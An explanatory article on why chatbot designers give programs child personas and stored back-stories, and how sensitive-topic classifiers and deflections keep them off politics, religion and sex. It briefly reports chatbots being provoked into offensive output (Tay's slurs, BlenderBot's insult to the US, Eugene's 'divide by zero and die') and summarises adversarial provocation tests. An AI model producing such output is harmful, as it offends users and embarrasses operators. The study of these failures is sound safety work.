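# Child Personas and Fixed Back-Stories in Chatbots: How They Steer Away from Controversial Topics, and What They Cost

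## What a chatbot character and a stored back-story are

A child persona is a character, presented as a child, that a chatbot plays. The child usually has a name, an age, a family and some favourite things, which stay the same from one conversation to the next because someone wrote them down in advance. Well-known examples include Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a 13-year-old boy in contests for humanlike conversation, and Shibuya Mirai, a seven-year-old boy from a ward of Tokyo. People expect a child to know little and make mistakes, so they more readily forgive a program that does the same. A child can also plausibly have nothing to say about politics, sex or religion, so the persona helps a chatbot avoid subjects its operator doesn't want it to discuss. A designer who chose a child so that users would forgive mistakes may never have thought about controversy.

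### Chatbots, personas and back-stories

The survey *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (Pereira, Coheur and colleagues, 2016) borrows a definition of a chatbot as a system that "seeks to mimic conversation rather than understand it", and adds that it should talk freely about any subject. The borrowed definition is dated, since people now give chatbots serious work to do. A chatbot meant to talk about any subject is called an *open-domain chatbot*. Task-oriented systems, by contrast, complete one kind of job. Fang's *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2019) gives the example of an early AT&T system that routed telephone calls to the right destination.

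People ask open-domain chatbots personal questions, such as what their favourite food is, that callers rarely ask a call router. *Let's Get Personal* (2023) lists what users asked Athena, a chatbot in Amazon's Alexa Prize competition, when it invited questions. They asked how old it was, whether it had a birthday, pets or friends, what it did in its free time, whether it ever got lonely and, in one case, whether it would rather be a strawberry or a cantaloupe.

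A chatbot needs to answer questions about itself consistently. It should not say it is seven years old in one answer and eleven in the next. Designers therefore give it a *persona*, a character with a name, age, manner and opinions, and a *back-story*, the fixed facts of the persona's life, such as family, school and hobbies. They can keep these facts in a *back-story store*, a written collection of expected questions about the persona, each with one or more prepared answers. Personas are not limited to child characters. *Emora* (2020) describes another Alexa Prize chatbot whose designers gave it a profile and opinions because they wanted it to be highly consistent with itself and to feel like a caring friend rather than an information desk.

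A *canned response* is an answer written in advance and delivered unchanged from the store. A *deflection* is a reply that avoids the question, usually by declining to answer or changing the subject. Many deflections are canned, though a chatbot can also compose one on the spot.

A child persona is a chatbot character who is a child, whatever the age of the people who talk to it. A reading tutor for eight-year-olds that speaks as an adult teacher or a cartoon owl is made for children but does not have a child persona. A chatbot also doesn't take on a child persona when an adult types "pretend I'm six and explain rain", because the user is the one playing a child. A toy that speaks as a child and talks to children would have a child persona, but it would also raise the problem of protecting its young users, which a child character with an adult audience does not.

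### Selecting a reply and generating one

The older way to make a chatbot talk is to write a script, which is a set of patterns, each paired with a reply. The program looks for a pattern that fits the user's message and prints the paired reply, sometimes after copying in a few of the user's own words. Apart from those copied words, an author wrote everything the program can print.

A language model builds its reply instead. *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1996) describes a simple early version of the method. Hutchens's program MegaHAL recorded which words followed each pair of words in a body of text, and how often. After "the cat" it might pick "sat", then look up what tends to follow "cat sat", and so on until it had a sentence. The sentences were mostly nonsense. A modern language model also adds one word or piece of a word at a time, but it uses a large neural network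 to work out the odds for each next piece, based on the conversation so far and any instructions from the operator, which can include the persona ("you are Nico, you are nine"). The replies are fluent and usually relevant, but nobody reads them before the user does, and the same question may get a different answer tomorrow. If the instructions don't mention whether Nico has a sister, the model may well invent one.

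A designer who wants a character's facts to stay fixed has a reason to use a stored back-story even when a language model is available. Adding a language model to the stored back-story is also useful, because no author can foresee everything a user will ask.

### The path of a message

Suppose that Nico is nine, lives with his grandmother and owns a tortoise called Biscuit. A simple system that plays him could handle each message in four steps:

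1. The message arrives as text. A voice system transcribes it first.
2. A *sensitive-topic classifier*, a model that labels a message as touching a listed subject such as politics or sex, checks it. If it finds such a subject, the program sends a deflection and stops there.
3. The program compares the message with the expected questions in the back-story store.
4. If a stored question is close enough, the program sends its prepared answer. If none is, a language model writes a reply, or the program sends a *fallback*, a stock line for messages that match nothing well enough.

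A user asks Nico if he has any pets. The classifier doesn't flag the question, and the store contains "Do you have a pet?", so the program replies with the stored line about Biscuit, who eats lettuce and bites fingers. Then the user asks who ought to win the election. The classifier labels this as politics, and the program replies, without consulting the store, that Nico doesn't know about that stuff and has swimming tomorrow. Next the user asks what Biscuit would do on the moon. This is harmless, but no author wrote an answer for it, so a language model with Nico's facts in its instructions makes up something about floating lettuce. A system without a language model would send a fallback such as "Huh? I don't get it."

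Because the program runs the check before it searches the store, it could deflect a question about whether Nico's grandmother goes to church even if an author had written an innocent answer to it. Deciding what counts as "close enough" in the last step is the most delicate part, and programs have used methods ranging from keyword lists to numerical measures of meaning.

Real systems come fairly close to this sketch. Sounding Board, which Fang and a University of Washington team built, won the first Alexa Prize in 2017 with conversations that lasted a little over ten minutes on average. It sorted users' questions into types, mostly with hand-written text patterns. Questions about the bot's name, birthday or hobbies went to what Fang calls a "backstory repository", which held several answers for each attribute so that the program could pick one at random and sound less repetitive. If the repository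 had no entry, the question went to Evi, an Amazon question-answering service. Evi's answers could be inconsistent with Sounding Board's character, because Evi was not written for it. Sensitive questions, which included requests for financial and legal advice (such as "which stock should I buy") as well as questions about sex, always got a deflection. The program also used a random pre-written deflection when it found no answer to a question of any other type, so users could not easily tell whether it was avoiding a subject or had failed to find an answer.

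An earlier program used much the same methods in a different order. Hutchens wrote HeX for a 1996 contest. It searched its hardwired replies first, then looked for trick questions, such as sums or nonsense words. If neither step produced a reply, it tried text from MegaHAL, if the text met certain criteria, such as containing at least two keywords. Its next option was to turn the user's sentence around with a template, and near the end of the list it accused the user of bad grammar. Hutchens used his own life as the back-story, so HeX was Jason from Perth, because he thought its answers would be more consistent if he wrote them all as himself.

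### Characters that excuse ignorance

Designers learned very early that the right character can make a program's gaps look natural. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes an MIT program that looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, split the sentence around it and reassembled the pieces. "It seems that you hate me" could become "What makes you think I hate you". When the program found no keyword, it printed a content-free remark or returned to something said earlier. Its rules were in a separate script, so the same program could in principle have played anyone. Weizenbaum made it a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects the patient's statements back. He chose this role because one party in a psychiatric interview is "free to assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world".

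Weizenbaum gives the example of a patient who mentions a long boat ride. If the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum points out that the speaker makes this assumption, and then credits the other side with knowledge and insight that may not exist. So the psychiatrist character excuses ELIZA's ignorance only if users know which character is talking. Weizenbaum found that ELIZA did best when users were told at the start to type to it as they would to a psychiatrist.

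ELIZA's therapist had almost no back-story, but PARRY, a simulated patient from Stanford, had a detailed one. *Artificial Paranoia* (Colby, Weber and Hilf, 1971) describes him as a single, 28-year-old post office clerk who had no siblings and seldom saw his parents. He liked films and horse racing, had attacked a bookmaker over an unpaid bet, and now feared that the underworld would take revenge. The program looked up the answers to opening questions about his name, age and work, so it was an early example of a stored back-story. If it recognised a personal topic but not the question, it printed a general comment about the topic. Some topics had a second comment to avoid repetition, and the designers thought that if two were too few, they should add more facts rather than more stock comments.

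PARRY also had sensitive subjects: sex, religion, family, education and his own appearance. As in Nico's case, the program checked for these before it tried to answer ordinary questions. A cautious company might draw up a similar list today, but Colby and colleagues used these subjects to provoke reactions, because they wanted to test a theory of paranoia. The program scored fear and anger up to a maximum of 20 each. A provocation raised a score by a set percentage of the gap between its current value and the maximum, so at 50 per cent, anger would rise from 10 to 15. After each exchange, anger fell by 1 point and fear by only 0.3. When fear was high, PARRY answered questions with suspicious questions, and in extreme cases he ended the interview.

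A paranoid character suited the software because a keyword program, like a paranoid person, reacts to a threatening word and ignores its context. When PARRY could not interpret a message, it could return to its story about the Mafia, which looked like paranoid rigidity.

Psychiatrists did no better than chance at telling transcripts of PARRY from transcripts of real patients. Hutchens attributes this to paranoid patients themselves being unresponsive and given to non sequiturs. Colby (1975), in *Ten Criticisms of PARRY*, was less impressed with such tests, because people will accept almost anything that arrives by teletype as human. The difference did show when raters scored language comprehension directly. On a scale from 0 to 9, a later version of PARRY got 5.48 and the patients got 7.42. Colby thought PARRY did reasonably well at being paranoid and at being a patient, but failed at being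 a person because it lacked knowledge.

He also showed that a store of good lines is of little use without a decent way to choose among them. Psychiatrists gave a version of PARRY that picked its lines at random a score of 5.94 for disordered thought, compared with 3.78 for the standard version and 2.99 for patients. This answered the charge that the canned lines alone made PARRY convincing and that any paranoid-sounding sentence would have served.

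Thomas Whalen went further by building a character whose circumstances limited what anyone could reasonably ask. Whalen had won the 1994 Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which judges type to people and programs and try to tell them apart. The 1994 rules restricted each conversation to one topic, but in 1995 judges could ask anything, so Whalen created Joe, a janitor. Joe was "only marginally literate", so he read no books or newspapers, and he worked nights, so he missed prime-time television. This gave him a reason not to know about most current affairs. Joe also had a story to tell, about a boss who wanted to fire him over a stolen radio, and Whalen had prepared answers to the questions he hoped it would prompt.

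In the transcript that Hutchens reproduces, when the judge asked Joe where he worked, he named the university and the building and described his duties. But when Joe complained of a bad stomach and the judge asked if he was taking anything for it, he replied, "Of course not. I never stole nothing in my life", presumably because the program had matched the word "taking" to a question about theft. He then swore at the judge and answered the protests with "Huh?" and "Beats me."

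Joe lost the contest. According to Whalen, as Hutchens relays it, the judges preferred their own topics to any that a program volunteered, and they disliked "I don't know" more than a non sequitur. They agreed that Joe had the best-defined personality in the contest but gave him no credit for it. That counts against the idea that a humble character is enough, although the judges were not ordinary users. All of them worked in or around the computer industry, most as journalists, and their job was to expose the machines. A determined person can still ask questions that a back-story makes unreasonable.

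Others kept using the device. Pereira and colleagues describe a virtual Hans Christian Andersen who does not yet remember everything the real Andersen knew. They also describe an old butler who guides visitors around a Portuguese palace and whose poor hearing explains his misunderstandings. According to Hutchens, a Loebner contestant had already simulated a young child by 1996. He lists the entry among the "creative and devious ways of restricting what the judges could talk about".

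## Why a designer would choose a child

Whalen gave Joe the janitor a night job and poor reading to explain why he knew so little about the news. A child character needs only an age. For a designer who also wants to keep a chatbot off controversial subjects, the argument for a child runs roughly as follows:

1. Users expect a child to know less than an adult and to have fewer opinions.
2. So when a child doesn't answer a question about politics or religion, the non-answer seems in character.
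3. So it annoys users less than a refusal from a chatbot with no such excuse.
4. Adults also hold back some subjects in front of children, so they ask fewer awkward questions in the first place.

Users will forgive a child persona's mistakes if they expect a child to know less. For the persona to stay out of controversy, they must also expect a child to have no opinion, yet many seven-year-olds who know few facts have firm views about subjects such as God.

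### Eugene Goostman

Vladimir Veselov and Eugene Demchenko, natives of Russia and Ukraine, created the chatbot Eugene in 2001. Veselov told RFE/RL (2014) that their team wanted a general text-processing tool that could, for instance, price an insurance policy, and that entering the Loebner Prize was a simple way to show it off. Demchenko invented the character, a 13-year-old boy from Odessa who has a guinea pig and whose father is a gynaecologist. Odessa has a reputation for humour, so they made the boy a joker. In his published life story, parts of which The World reprinted, aliens in a flying chamber pot capture a teacher, who later turns Eugene into a chatbot.

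The program chose among prepared answers, much as Joe and HeX had. In The Moscow Times' *Russian Bot First Ever to Pass Turing Test* (2014), Demchenko said that such programs basically cheat people by reacting to keywords and then searching a database for a fitting reply. He thought the project had "more to do with art than science". Veselov explained in The Calvert Journal's *Man vs machine* (2014) that when the program had no answer, it redirected the conversation by asking a question.

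In June 2012 Eugene won a contest at Bletchley Park against four other chatbots. The Aperiodical's *Turing centenary Turing Test results* reports that Eugene fooled the 30 judges 29 per cent of the time. This was just short of the 30 per cent pass mark that contest organisers derived from a prediction Alan Turing made in 1950. He predicted that within about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying a machine after five minutes.

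Eugene beat the mark in June 2014 at the Royal Society in London. According to Warwick and Shah's *Can machines think?* (2015), each judge typed to a hidden human and a hidden machine side by side for five minutes, then classified each as human, machine or unsure. One judge, the computer scientist Luke Hunsberger, estimated that this left time for only four or five exchanges with each. Ten of the 30 judges failed to identify Eugene as a machine. The University of Reading's press release, *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), said that he had convinced 33 per cent of the judges that he was human. This slightly overstates the result, because only six of the ten classified him as human and the other four were unsure.

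The runner-up, Elbot, scored 27 per cent without playing a child. It convinced eight judges and Eugene convinced ten, a difference that could easily be luck.

Veselov said in that press release that the main idea was that Eugene could claim to know anything, but his age made it perfectly reasonable that he didn't know everything. He had told a reporter in 2012 that a boy of 13 was "not too old to know everything and not too young to know nothing". The age was a compromise, because a toddler would have an even better excuse for not knowing things but very little to talk about.

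After critics focused on the character's age, Veselov played down its importance. RFE/RL asked if he had picked a teenager because people expect less skilful answers from one. He replied that this "may have been part of the reasoning", but that anyone can say they don't know something and programs don't have to imitate professors. He told The Calvert Journal that adults don't know everything either. His earlier statements are probably a better guide to the team's thinking, because he made them before the criticism.

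Critics objected that the character's age was an excuse. NeuroBanter's *The importance of being Eugene* (2014) called it gaming the system, since the boy's foreignness excused his clumsy English and his age lowered expectations of his answers. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist writing on Blogs.Harvard (2014), pointed out that Loebner contestants had long given their programs built-in excuses. He recalled a parody by John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". In response to a program that played a paranoid patient, McCarthy offered an electric typewriter as a model of an autistic child. The typewriter only hums, whatever anyone types, and according to McCarthy no expert could tell the transcripts from real ones. The joke is cruel, but the objection is fair, because anything can play a character that excuses every failure.

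None of this concerns controversy. The closest thing to a test is an exchange described in an article carried by The World. In 2014, after Russia had seized Crimea, a reporter asked an online version of Eugene who should control it. Eugene answered "I don't share this point of view" and asked where the reporter came from. When the reporter mentioned unrest in Ukraine, Eugene replied that it was a big country and a very poor place. When asked if he supported the new government, he said "To some extend. That's all I can tell you", and asked about the reporter's job.

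This could pass for a cautious child steering away from politics, but a designer who wanted to avoid the subject would hardly have written some of Eugene's other lines. When the reporter remarked that Eugene didn't seem to want to talk politics, he said that whoever has money has power, then joked about Russia, Ukraine and Belarus stealing gas and dividing up warships. He also made crude sexual jokes about his guinea pig and his father's profession.

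The evasion looks like an ordinary fallback. When The Calvert Journal asked Eugene about his greatest regret, he replied in much the same words, asking where it came from. Veselov told RFE/RL that the team had not prepared him for questions about the crisis because new patterns can overlap with old ones and make the whole program worse. The program still had Leonid Kuchma as president of Ukraine, though he left office in 2005, when a boy born in 2001 would have been three or four.

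### Shibuya Mirai

Shibuya Mirai's makers introduced him as an AI and had no judges to fool. He launched in November 2017 on LINE, a Japanese messaging app, as part of a campaign to tell people about Shibuya Ward's plans for its future. Microsoft's *AI in Japan* describes him as a smart seven-year-old whose hobbies are photography and observing humans. His job was to help the ward's 224,000 people use local services and to give officials a better idea of public opinion. He made the news when the mayor granted him official residency.

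The fullest account comes from two employees of Dentsu, the advertising agency that designed him. Otaki, in *"AI Character Chatbot" Becomes a Shibuya Resident!*, describes the campaign, and his colleague Shinya Miura explains the character. They wanted a child mainly to symbolize the ward's future and grow up alongside it. Miura adds that making him a child reduces risk, because users are more forgiving of "AI imperfections".

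Dentsu's copywriters, together with the ward, led the effort to fit the software to the character. The team wrote his profile by imagining what people would say to a primary school boy. They gave him a detailed family so that he could talk about many sides of Shibuya, and photography as a hobby so that users could send him pictures. He had a slightly polite manner and wrote mostly in hiragana, the phonetic script that Japanese children learn first.

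To answer questions about his profile, the ward and its administration accurately, the program used information the team had taught it in advance. For casual chat, it composed replies on the spot using the engine behind Rinna, Microsoft's high-school-girl chatbot. A separate "guardian" AI then checked what he said, to stop him reacting to inappropriate comments or making dangerous statements.

The guardian is the part of Mirai's design that matters most for handling controversy. Dentsu's team write that this feature lets them confidently allow him to converse freely. They don't credit his age with that. Being a child might still have helped, but they did not rely on it.

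Giving Mirai no opinions would also have been odd, because Dentsu wanted him to represent the views of Shibuya's people and hoped his conversations would influence how the ward was run. He would have been useless for this if he avoided talking about local government.

After 11 months, Mirai had about 19,000 friends on LINE and had held about 1.3 million conversations, or roughly 68 per friend. This suggests that people liked him, or at least came back. We can't tell whether they liked him because he was a child, since there was no adult version to compare him with, and the designers had added games and a stamp card that rewarded daily chats.

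None of Veselov, Demchenko or Dentsu's team say they chose a child to avoid controversy, and no other maker is known to have said so first-hand. Miura comes closest, but the risk he mentions is that users won't forgive the software's faults. The idea that a child character helps an operator avoid politics, sex or religion is therefore an inference from what such a character could do.

### What people expect of a child

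Eugene's makers and critics agree that a young age lowers expectations, but disagree about whether using one is clever or cheating. The chatbot's success in 2014 is weak evidence of this effect on expectations, because most of the judges it fooled had no way to know the character's age.

Warwick and Shah print all ten conversations in which Eugene escaped detection, and he gives his age in only one of them. Of the six judges who marked him as human, two thought he was a teenager, though one of them thought he was a girl, and two others thought he was an adult. Warwick and Shah acknowledge that he usually didn't reveal the basis of his character. But the organisers had told every judge that the hidden humans might include children, so a childish reply may have seemed less suspicious.

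They attribute his success partly to having a character, but also to the occasional spelling mistake and the stock questions he used to control the conversation. A character of any age could have used those. John Barnden, an AI researcher whom The Aperiodical quotes on the 2012 contest, thought that any appearance of a personality would probably help to persuade judges. But he warned that showing that Eugene's personality gave him his edge would require comparing two versions of the program, one with its personality suppressed, which neither contest did.

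Studies of other chatbots offer some support for the idea that a character can set expectations. Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023), in *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, argue that people who try an experimental chatbot lack an "expectation baseline". They can assume a certain level of knowledge and conversational skill in another person, but with a chatbot they have to work out what sort of conversation is possible while holding it. They also lack a picture of who is speaking, which people normally use to interpret what they hear. A child with a name and a family would give them both a baseline and a picture of the speaker.

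Behrooz and colleagues had 40 people chat with one of Meta's chatbots for 10 to 20 minutes, and showed half of them a simple abstract face, not a child or any detailed character. Those who saw the face rated the chatbot's emotional awareness at 3.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.5 for those who didn't. Most other differences were too small to be sure of with 20 people in each group. Most participants said the face hadn't affected them, which suggests that asking users is a poor way to find out whether a persona matters.

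The study's designers kept the face abstract because a more specific character would lead users to talk about that character. If the chatbot is a frog, they write, many conversations will probably be about frogs. They worried that this would distort their data, but it would help an operator who wants to avoid politics. A boy with a tortoise invites questions about tortoises. This may be a better reason to choose a child than the one about forgiveness, because it doesn't depend on users accepting a non-answer. But the same reasoning applies to a frog, so it isn't a reason to prefer a child to any other harmless character.

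*Entertaining and Opinionated but Too Controlling* (Bowden, Juraska and colleagues, 2019) describes SlugBot, a chatbot that competed for the 2018 Alexa Prize. Its designers gave it a "geeky" personality so that users would expect it to talk about science, video games and films. Several participants in a follow-up study with 16 people commented on this personality, and Bowden and colleagues think it may have guided them towards subjects the program could handle. But SlugBot also opened by offering to talk about things the user was interested in. One participant said this offer set very high expectations, and several were disappointed that SlugBot couldn't manage small talk about the weather or petrol prices. A child persona might disappoint users in the same way if the operator introduces it as a boy who can chat about anything.

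SlugBot's users also liked it to have opinions. After a long exchange about dinosaurs, one participant found its reply "in-depth and opinionated" and thought it showed higher intelligence. So a character with no views on anything would probably be dull. A child can have strong views about dinosaurs, which may be enough for a designer who only wants to avoid a few subjects. None of these studies tested whether people expect a child to have fewer opinions about politics or religion, so that half of the opening premise rests on common sense.

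### When a non-answer fits

In The Conversation's *Eugene the Turing test-beating teenbot reveals more about humans than computers*, the researcher Anders Sandberg explains how Eugene's teenage persona helped hide the program's weaknesses. When asked to solve a problem, the program refuses, as people expect a stubborn teenager to do. Sandberg thinks Eugene would have had a harder time as a 50-year-old university professor. But he adds that a real 13-year-old could probably solve the simple logic problems that Eugene avoided.

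Eugene's persona as a 13-year-old excuses only what a child of that age plausibly wouldn't know or want to discuss, and his gaps were much wider. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked him which was bigger, a shoebox or Mount Everest, Eugene said he couldn't choose right now. Asked how many legs a camel has, he said "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?", and he gave the same answer for an ant. When the inventor Ray Kurzweil asked him for two plus two, Eugene refused in a way that may be in character for a 13-year-old. He accused Kurzweil of being a robot, gave away the answer by saying the robot's password was "2 + 2=4.0", and told him to divide by zero and die.

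Being a child should work better as an excuse for dodging political questions than for failing at arithmetic, because a boy with no view about Crimea is more believable than one who can't count a camel's legs. An exchange from the 2014 contest suggests how a character might help. Bennie Mols, one of the judges, writes in Communications of the ACM that he asked an unidentified chatbot what it thought of the situation in Ukraine. It called the question difficult and promised to get back to him the next day. Mols immediately decided that he was talking to a machine, because he thought no human would answer like that in such a test.

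When Eugene told another judge that he was from Odessa, the judge mentioned that it was in the news a lot. Eugene replied, "I've dropped out of news with all this competition, sorry". This judge was unsure whether Eugene was human, but still gave him 100 out of 100 for human conversation. A busy boy who hasn't seen the news is certainly more believable than a speaker who needs a day to think. But an adult contestant could have given the same excuse, and the two judges asked different questions, so comparing their conversations doesn't show whether the child persona helped.

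### Whether the excuse makes a non-answer less annoying

A reply can be in character and still irritate people, as Joe the janitor's "I don't know" did.

SlugBot's users were kinder. The program often misunderstood them, and when it did, it apologised and said it was "not good" at certain things. Most participants liked this awkward manner, and several said it made SlugBot seem more human, but others found so many apologies tedious. Almost all of them complained that in general conversation the program had too much control and didn't let them contribute. Eugene's habit of answering a question with a question helped in a five-minute test, but it might well annoy someone who talks to the chatbot every day for a month.

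The same hope for an excuse appears in *UX Personas for defining robot's character and personality* (Damiano, Gena and colleagues, 2022), which describes a project in Turin that used a Pepper humanoid robot to help autistic children practise everyday skills such as making a snack. In the first sessions the robot had no character and answered with pre-recorded sentences. The children soon realised that people were operating it. Most then amused themselves by asking silly or unanswerable questions, and some managed to crash it. When it couldn't understand or answer them, they became tense.

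The designers therefore wrote Pepper a biography, with a family, tastes and goals. They thought a richer personality would narrow the children's expectations to a manageable set of topics and "create justifications for its inadequacies". However, they ran out of time to put the character into the robot, so they don't know whether it would have calmed the children.

It is a reasonable guess that people resent a child's "I don't know" less than a refusal, and Barnden's experiment could help test this too. One chatbot could give the same non-answers to the same political questions while playing a child, an adult or no particular character, and users could rate how annoying they found it.

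### What adults say in front of a child

There is little evidence for the last premise, which concerns the questions people ask. The 2014 judges could raise any subject "within the boundaries of courtesy", and they knew that some of the hidden humans might be children. In the ten conversations that Warwick and Shah print, nobody asks about sex, and politics comes up only in the remark about Odessa. That could be because adults watch their words near children, but one would expect the same of strangers who have five minutes to talk at the Royal Society and know that the organisers will keep a transcript.

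Users of a public chatbot are in a different position, because they usually know there is no child. The reporter who asked Eugene about Crimea wasn't worried about upsetting a boy. Someone who wants to make a chatbot say something embarrassing may even find a child character more tempting, and users do send sexual messages to child characters. Dentsu evidently expected this, since one of the guardian AI's tasks was to stop Mirai reacting to inappropriate comments. If the premise holds at all, it probably holds for users who play along with the character, and an operator doesn't have to worry about them.

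### Language models that act like a child

Eugene's ignorance was mostly real. The program couldn't answer a question unless someone had written an answer or it could look one up or calculate it. The sum he did for Kurzweil while refusing to do it was an exception. But a language model playing a child can usually answer the questions that its character can't or won't.

When an operator tells a model that it is seven years old, the neural network doesn't change and keeps everything it learned in training. The instruction changes which words are likely to come next, so that a remark about sweets costing more replaces an explanation of inflation. The model only acts as if it knew less, and a reply that it doesn't know what an election is would be false. A designer may care more about how convincing the act is.

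Early experiments found that language models were fairly good at imitating children. In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) told models to be people of various ages and had them play a game in which they repeatedly chose between two options with unknown rewards. A player has to decide how long to keep trying both options before settling on the one that seems better. Models that pretended to be children of different ages explored in patterns that resembled the stages of human development.

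In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities to fit the persona they simulate* (2024), Milička, Marklová and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six and gave them false-belief tasks. For example, someone puts an object down and leaves, another person moves it, and the child has to say where the first person will look for it. Very young children tend to name the object's real location because they don't take into account that the first person didn't see it being moved. The simulated children gave more correct answers and used more complex language as the age they were assigned increased. GPT-4 followed the development of real children more closely than GPT-3.5, but under some conditions it was too accurate for the age it was playing.

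Later work found that this is hard to control. In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025), Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar gave 11 models 489 questions from a national test of American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. Real pupils had answered the same questions, so the researchers could place models and pupils on one scale of ability. Without special instructions, the strong general-purpose models did better than the average pupil in every grade. Telling a model to answer like a pupil in a given grade changed its score, but no combination of model and instruction matched the average pupil across both subjects and all three grades.

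So a language model is likely to fail in the opposite way from Eugene, who couldn't do what a 13-year-old can. A model playing nine-year-old Nico might talk convincingly about his tortoise and then handle fractions like a much older pupil. These experiments measured skill at games, reasoning, reading and mathematics. They included no questions to a simulated child about abortion or the president, so an operator can't assume from them that a model which plays a child well will also avoid giving opinions.

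## Which subjects are avoided and what the chatbot says instead

A language model playing a nine-year-old may still tell users who should be president, so an operator who wants to prevent this has to list the subjects to avoid, find a way to recognise them, and write replies for the character to give instead.

### Drawing up the list

Some operators decide which subjects to avoid after a public embarrassment. In 2016 Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to repeat racist slurs, and the company took it offline after 16 hours. Tay's successor, Zo, refused to discuss politics or religion. According to Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, nearly all the religions, places and people that Zo avoided corresponded to the abuse that Tay had failed to block.

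Other chatbots avoid subjects that a government won't tolerate. Microsoft confirmed in 2016 that its Chinese chatbot Xiaoice (also written XiaoBing) filtered certain topics, but didn't say whether these were political. *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics* (Lui, 2016) describes reports that it gave evasive answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre and a nickname for President Xi Jinping. The filter evidently had gaps. Fortune (2017) reports that the Chinese company Tencent took Xiaoice offline in August 2017 after the chatbot said its "China dream is to go to America". Tencent also removed another chatbot, BabyQ, which had answered no when asked if it loved the Communist Party.

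*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) describes a more deliberate approach. The researchers worked at Facebook AI Research on BlenderBot, an open-domain chatbot trained on Reddit and on conversations between paid workers. They chose to avoid politics, religion, drug use, medical advice, and sex and dating, because an opinion may upset people who hold the opposite one and bad advice may hurt someone who follows it. They also needed training data, so the list partly reflects which subjects have Reddit forums.

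They add that other chatbots might need a longer list of subjects to avoid. Sounding Board, for instance, also deflected requests for financial and legal advice. A shorter list may suit a character like Shibuya Mirai, who could hardly have done his job without discussing local government.

Their two reasons protect different people. If a user asks Nico whether God exists and he says he doesn't know, the operator avoids an argument and the user loses very little. If the user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, the same reply protects the operator but may leave the user in danger.

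### Recognising a listed subject

Xu and colleagues trained their sensitive-topic classifier on Reddit discussions. They collected lists of forums on each sensitive subject and used the discussions there as examples of that subject, and discussions from all other forums as examples of safe conversation. The classifier, a neural network with 256 million parameters, learned to predict from part of a discussion which kind of forum it came from. Nobody has to label messages by hand, and an operator can repeat the process as new controversies appear. But the labels are rough, because not every message in a religious forum is about religion, and people also argue about religion elsewhere.

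The researchers therefore tested the classifier on 131 new conversations in which pairs of paid workers discussed an assigned subject. The table shows the classifier's precision (how often the labels it applied were right) and recall (the share of messages on each subject that it found).

| Subject | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 88% | 89% |
| Religion | 88% | 87% |
| Drugs | 89% | 80% |
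| Medical advice | 82% | 71% |
| Sex and dating | 78% | 32% |

Xu and colleagues suspect that the classifier did badly on sex and dating because Reddit's sexual forums have little in common with the workers' conversations about relationships. They also set a higher cut-off for this label, 0.7 compared with 0.55 for the others. They tuned the cut-offs to catch enough sensitive messages without flagging too much small talk.

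An ordinary filter for offensive language cannot replace a topic classifier, because people can discuss abortion or heroin without swearing or insulting anyone. When the researchers ran such a filter on the same test conversations, it flagged fewer than 10 per cent of the messages.

### What the change of subject achieved

In the finished system, the classifier checked both the user's message and BlenderBot's reply. If it flagged either, the program sent a canned line asking if the user wanted to talk about something else, and suggested a topic at random from a list of 1,087 safe ones. The conversation then carried on as normal. In examples from a version that reacted to offensive messages, the suggested topics included Cheetos and the singer Gary Numan.

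Xu and colleagues measured safety with 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something offensive. Each system wrote the next reply, and three people judged it. BlenderBot's replies were acceptable 55.0 per cent of the time without a filter and 73.3 per cent with the topic classifier. A filter for offensive language did better by itself, at 87.2 per cent, and one trained on similar attempts to provoke chatbots reached 94.4 per cent. Adding the topic classifier to this second filter raised the figure to 96.6 per cent, or about four more acceptable replies out of 180.

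So avoiding whole subjects did little more to prevent offence once a good filter was in place. But the test wasn't designed to measure controversy. A polite endorsement of a presidential candidate might well have passed, even though an operator may worry about that more than about swearing.

Xu and colleagues also showed people pairs of conversations and asked which chatbot they would prefer for a long conversation. BlenderBot with the topic classifier lost to plain BlenderBot by 37 per cent to 63, but when the researchers added the filter for offensive language as well, people liked it exactly as much as the original. Frequent changes of subject could explain the loss, since the classifier changed the subject in 8 per cent of replies in ordinary chat, roughly three times as often as the offensive-language filter. But the combined version also did so in 8 per cent of replies, and the researchers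 don't know why it did better. It would be unwise to put much weight on the loss, although it led them to prefer deploying the offensive-language filter without the topic classifier.

Some failures don't belong to any subject on the list. When someone asked BlenderBot if it had a least favourite country, it replied that it lived in the US and hated it there, even with the better offensive-language filter switched on. A child character will get many questions like this, since asking a child about favourites is an obvious way to start a conversation.

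### Four replies to one question

Suppose that a user asks Nico who should win the election, and the classifier flags the question. The operator could have prepared any of these replies:

- A generic change of subject: "Do you want to talk about something else? How about volcanoes?"
- An in-character line: "I don't know about that stuff. I've got swimming tomorrow."
- An open refusal: "I'm a chatbot playing a nine-year-old, and I don't discuss elections."
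- A balanced answer: "People who like the government talk about jobs. People who want a new one talk about hospitals."

Suggesting a new topic takes the least work, because one template works for every subject. It also seems to work better than an apology. Xu and colleagues trained some versions of BlenderBot to produce canned lines without a separate filter. The version that suggested a random topic scored 46 per cent to the original's 54, which was close to chance. The version that said it wasn't sure what to say and thanked the user for sharing lost by 40 to 60. The researchers think a new topic helps because it gives people something to talk about. An abrupt change of topic can also sound more natural from a nine-year-old than from an adult.

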